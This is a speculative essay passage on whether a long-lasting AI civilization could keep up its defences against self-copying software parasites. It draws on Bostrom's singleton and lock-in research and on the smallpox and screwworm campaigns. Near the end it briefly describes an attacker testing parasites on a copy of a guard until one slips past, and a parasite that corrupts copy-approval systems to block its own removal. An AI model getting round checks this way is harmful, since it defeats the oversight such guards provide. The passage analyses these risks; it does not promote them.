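In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main reason to think a singleton could sustain such a defence. He worried that competition would weed out minds that spend time on play, art or friendship, but the reasoning applies to anything that doesn't raise output. A state that protects such minds falls behind rivals that don't, so selection returns at the level of whole states. A singleton has no rivals to fall behind, so it can keep up its defences.

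Bostrom thought that advanced societies could reduce copying errors to almost nothing. But minds also change as they learn, and combining parts of different minds can have unexpected results. Preventing all unwanted variants might require a "fossilized" world in which nobody may experiment. Bostrom preferred to use taxes and subsidies to change which variants do well, and to ban only the most dangerous. For parasites, this could mean charging every program for the storage and copying it uses, so that a component that contributed nothing would run out of money.

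Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggested that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent internal challenges. But he lists the ability to prevent threats among a singleton's powers, so calling a civilization a singleton assumes much of what we want to know. Technically Exists (2018), in *Singletons and universal inevitable threats*, doubted that any agency would have this ability, because some threats might destroy it whatever it did. In the 2017 equations, a parasite with a q above 10 is such a threat, because no defence can keep it out when α is 0.1.

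*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for long-term stability. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds, would make it feasible for an institution to preserve complex goals exactly and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would need enough power to defend itself, which it might get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. The paper does not claim that this is likely or desirable.

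Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors read the founding documents differently. Digital minds don't have to die, and error-correcting storage can preserve them exactly. If officials disagreed about whether a defence was still necessary, they could run a stored copy of one of its designers and ask.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI's values might shift as it learns, especially if those values consist of many habits and intuitions, as they seem to in people. They propose having many systems check one another and using earlier versions to restore any that drift. This would work better for goals than for defences, which have to keep up with new parasites. A defensive system restored to a version from a thousand years ago would know nothing about the parasites discovered since. It would have to learn about them from later records, and a parasite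 might be hidden in those records.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as a weak point of that argument, calling his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noting that it lacks an in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can test an institution over a million years. A later survey, *What is lock-in?*, gives Riedel's definition, under which a singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. A civilization could meet this definition and still let its defences lapse if it wrongly judged that its values no longer required them.

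If the civilization reviewed its defences once a century, and wrongly dropping one even once was fatal, it would have to make that mistake in fewer than about one in 14,000 reviews to have an even chance of lasting a million years. If it usually noticed the mistake and restored the defence in time, it could err far more often and have the same chance.

### Cuts and false alarms

Cutting a defence can look safe until it goes too far. In the earlier example, with q = 3 and α = 0.1, a defence of strength e = 4 keeps out any parasite with a q below 3.57. Cutting e to 3 lets the hosts copy themselves about 8 per cent faster and lowers the limit to 3.08, so the parasite still cannot spread. The cut would look like a success to anyone judging by results. Cutting e to 2 speeds up the hosts by a further 8 per cent but lowers the limit to 2.5, and the parasite invades.

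Each parasite then leaves an average of 1.2 copies in its lifetime, and its numbers take about 46 lifetimes to grow 10,000-fold. If somebody restores the defence while parasites are still rare, the parasites die out again. If nobody is monitoring, the damage may not become obvious until there are too many parasites for even the old defence to control. A singleton that expected to make mistakes would therefore do well to keep monitoring for parasites even after it had cut everything else.

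A defence that judges new code can also block useful changes. Suppose one update in a million contains a parasite, and a checker wrongly rejects one harmless update in a thousand. It will reject about a thousand harmless updates for every parasite that appears. If parasites become a thousand times rarer, it will reject about a million for each one, even though it works as well as before. A defence therefore looks more like an obstacle as it succeeds in making parasites rare. A checksum avoids this problem when the aim is an exact copy, but not when somebody wants to make a change.

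A singleton could make its defences harder to cut by making other things depend on them, as Zürcher and colleagues did when they locked the new genetic code into their bacteria. If programs could not run without passing a check, a department could not save money by skipping it. But the singleton could still redesign the system, and might need to if a parasite became able to pass the check.

### Smallpox

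People have twice had to decide what to do about a defence that had largely succeeded. The first case is smallpox, a viral disease whose more severe form killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against it that cost about $300 million. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The United States had already stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the remaining countries had stopped by the mid-1980s.

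The end of routine smallpox vaccination looks like the loss of an unused defence in bacteria, but people chose it deliberately and for good reasons. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. Vaccinating the approximately 130 million children born each year would therefore kill about 130 of them to prevent a disease that no longer circulates. Governments also kept some protection in reserve, including vaccine stocks and laboratories able to recognise the virus. The decision has worked so far, with no natural case for 49 years.

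Routine smallpox vaccination ended after the disease was eradicated, so most people alive today have no immunity. The known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, but destroying them would not remove the risk permanently. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had built the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Anyone with the recorded sequence of an eradicated virus and enough skill might bring it back. A software parasite would be even easier to bring back from a record, and defenders would want to keep records to recognise it.

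A planner who drops a defence because its main target has gone may not know what else it was stopping. The smallpox vaccine also protected people against mpox, a related virus. Routine vaccination ended after smallpox was eradicated. Mpox became more common in Africa as the vaccinated share of the population fell, and in 2022 it spread around the world.

### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. It isn't a genetic parasite, because it copies its own genome, but the campaign against it shows what can happen to a defence that people intend to keep. Workers breed huge numbers of flies, sterilise them and release them. A female normally mates only once, so she leaves no offspring if her mate is sterile.

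The method depends on sterile males outnumbering wild ones. Suppose a female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters. With nine sterile males for each wild one, only a tenth of females have a fertile mate, and the wild population halves in a generation. If the wild population triples and the number of released flies stays the same, there are only three sterile males for each wild one. A quarter of females then have a fertile mate, and the population grows by 25 per cent. A supply of flies large enough to hold a barrier can be too small to stop the wild population growing once the barrier has failed.

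Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, dates the eradication of screwworm in the United States to 1966. The United States and Mexico then pushed the fly south with the help of a factory in Chiapas that opened in 1976. The factory made up to 500 million flies a week, according to East Foundation's *A U.S. Mexico Partnership Beat Screwworms. Why Are They Back* (2026). Colombia One's *The US War on Flesh-Eating Worms in Latin America* reports that Mexico declared itself free of the parasite in 1991 and Costa Rica followed in 2000. It puts the cost of eradication at about $955 million for the United States and Mexico and $341 million for Central America.

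The permanent barrier was at the Darién Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* describes a factory, completed in Panama in 2006, that can make up to 100 million flies a week. The US Department of Agriculture has paid 90 per cent of the programme's costs, and estimated in 2025 that this saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year. At that rate, ignoring inflation, seven months of savings would have covered the cost of the whole eradication campaign.

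Even so, the barrier failed. Panama's cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. According to a Newsweek story carried by Magzter, the system began to break down in 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted supplies and record numbers of people and animals were moving through the region. The fly then spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. According to Salon's *We once rid the US of this nasty parasite* (2025), American officials sent most of the scarce sterile flies to Mexico in February 2025 instead of rebuilding the barrier in Panama.

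The first US case of the current outbreak came on 3 June 2026. That month, both parties agreed that the country was producing far too few sterile flies (Birenbaum, 2026, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*). By October, Gibbs reports, Central America and Mexico had recorded more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. The United States had 139 cases by mid-November, 53 of them that month (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states*). A shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response at the end of November (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). Texas, New Mexico and Arizona had restrictions on moving livestock (Scott, 2026, *More New World screwworm cases are detected*).

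People still remembered the screwworm and took it seriously. It remained common in South America, where the American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm* (2025) puts annual losses at about $3.6 billion. But the region had only a fifth of the old Chiapas factory's production capacity, which was enough for normal years but left little to spare for a bad one. In biology, regular invasions are supposed to keep a defence in place, and here they did, but the defence that remained was too weak.

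A singleton might have done better, since it would not have had to coordinate several governments. It could also learn from the mistake by keeping spare capacity, even though this looks wasteful in most years. But the Darién barrier held for less than two decades after the new factory opened, and a civilization hoping to last a million years would need to be far better at maintaining its defences.

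### Identical copies, distance and rivals

An AI civilization made of copies of one trusted mind would easily agree on a defence, but the copies would also share that mind's flaws, so a parasite that fooled one guard could fool every identical guard. An attacker could obtain one copy and test parasites on it in private until one worked. Guards of different designs would help against this, as they would against accidental failures in checking.

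The defence itself can be the shared flaw. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that protects computers from attack, and about 8.5 million Windows machines running the software crashed.

Bostrom recognised the general danger, writing that with a singleton all the eggs are in one basket. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, and mentioned that it could also use evolutionary algorithms to create diversity. However, minds in different societies may disagree about how many resources to devote to defence, and evolutionary algorithms create the variation and selection from which parasites can arise. A civilization could limit that risk by running the algorithms in isolation and checking their output.

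Distance makes central control harder. A message to the nearest star takes 4.2 years, so a colony there that asked for instructions would wait about eight and a half years. A parasite that spread by 20 per cent a month would grow about a hundred-millionfold in that time. Each colony would therefore need its own guards with the authority to act alone, and the centre could not quickly tell whether they were still doing their job.

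But distance also slows parasites down. If a colony held every incoming program for a year before running it, any warning sent less than a year after the program would arrive before the program ran. A widely spread civilization is therefore less likely to lose everything at once, though it is more likely to have a neglected outpost. An outpost full of parasites would matter much less if the other colonies kept checking what it sent.

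If the civilization is not fully unified, the argument for lasting defence loses its main premise. Suppose one of two equal powers drops its defences and so grows 1 per cent faster each year than the other. It will be twice the other's size after 70 years and a thousand times its size after about 700. The careful power may give up its defences long before then, and Bostrom expects that powers able to foresee such a defeat would change their policies early.

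This applies only while parasites are rare. If they strike often, a power without defences suffers most, and competition favours rivals that kept theirs. Rivals might also make parasites to use against each other, which would give everyone a reason to keep defences up but would also mean more parasites. Incomplete unity therefore threatens defences most during long periods with few parasites.

### Would contained parasites break the civilization up?

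Even if parasites could never be eliminated, they might not threaten the civilization's unity. About half of human DNA comes from mobile elements, and people still function as single organisms. New copies of one such element, Alu, sometimes land in important genes and cause diseases such as haemophilia, but most old copies do little. Koonin and colleagues note that cells often reuse sequences from genetic parasites for their own functions, including defence. For instance, the enzymes that shuffle our antibody genes descend from a transposon.

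Bostrom takes a similar view of minds that lack the qualities people value. Most of them could be harmless or useful, and he worries only about those that reduce the total resources available to the minds that matter. By that standard, a parasite that filled half a civilization's storage might be tolerable if storage was plentiful. Losing more than a third of the hosts, as in the example based on Berezovskaya and colleagues' coexistence model, would be much more serious, though still not fatal.

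The comparison with organisms leaves out the hosts that parasites wiped out. It also relies on most genes in a body sharing an interest in suppressing parasites. The parts of an AI civilization would share that interest only if they succeeded or failed together. A region that could prosper by exporting its parasites to others would have little reason to control them.

How much harm a parasite does also depends on what it affects. HIV infects only a small fraction of the body's cells, but many of them are the helper T cells that coordinate the immune response, so untreated patients usually die of other diseases. An AI civilization might carry vast amounts of useless code for millions of years without breaking up, but a much smaller parasite in the systems that decide what to copy could be far more dangerous, because it could make them approve other parasites or reject updates that would remove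 it.
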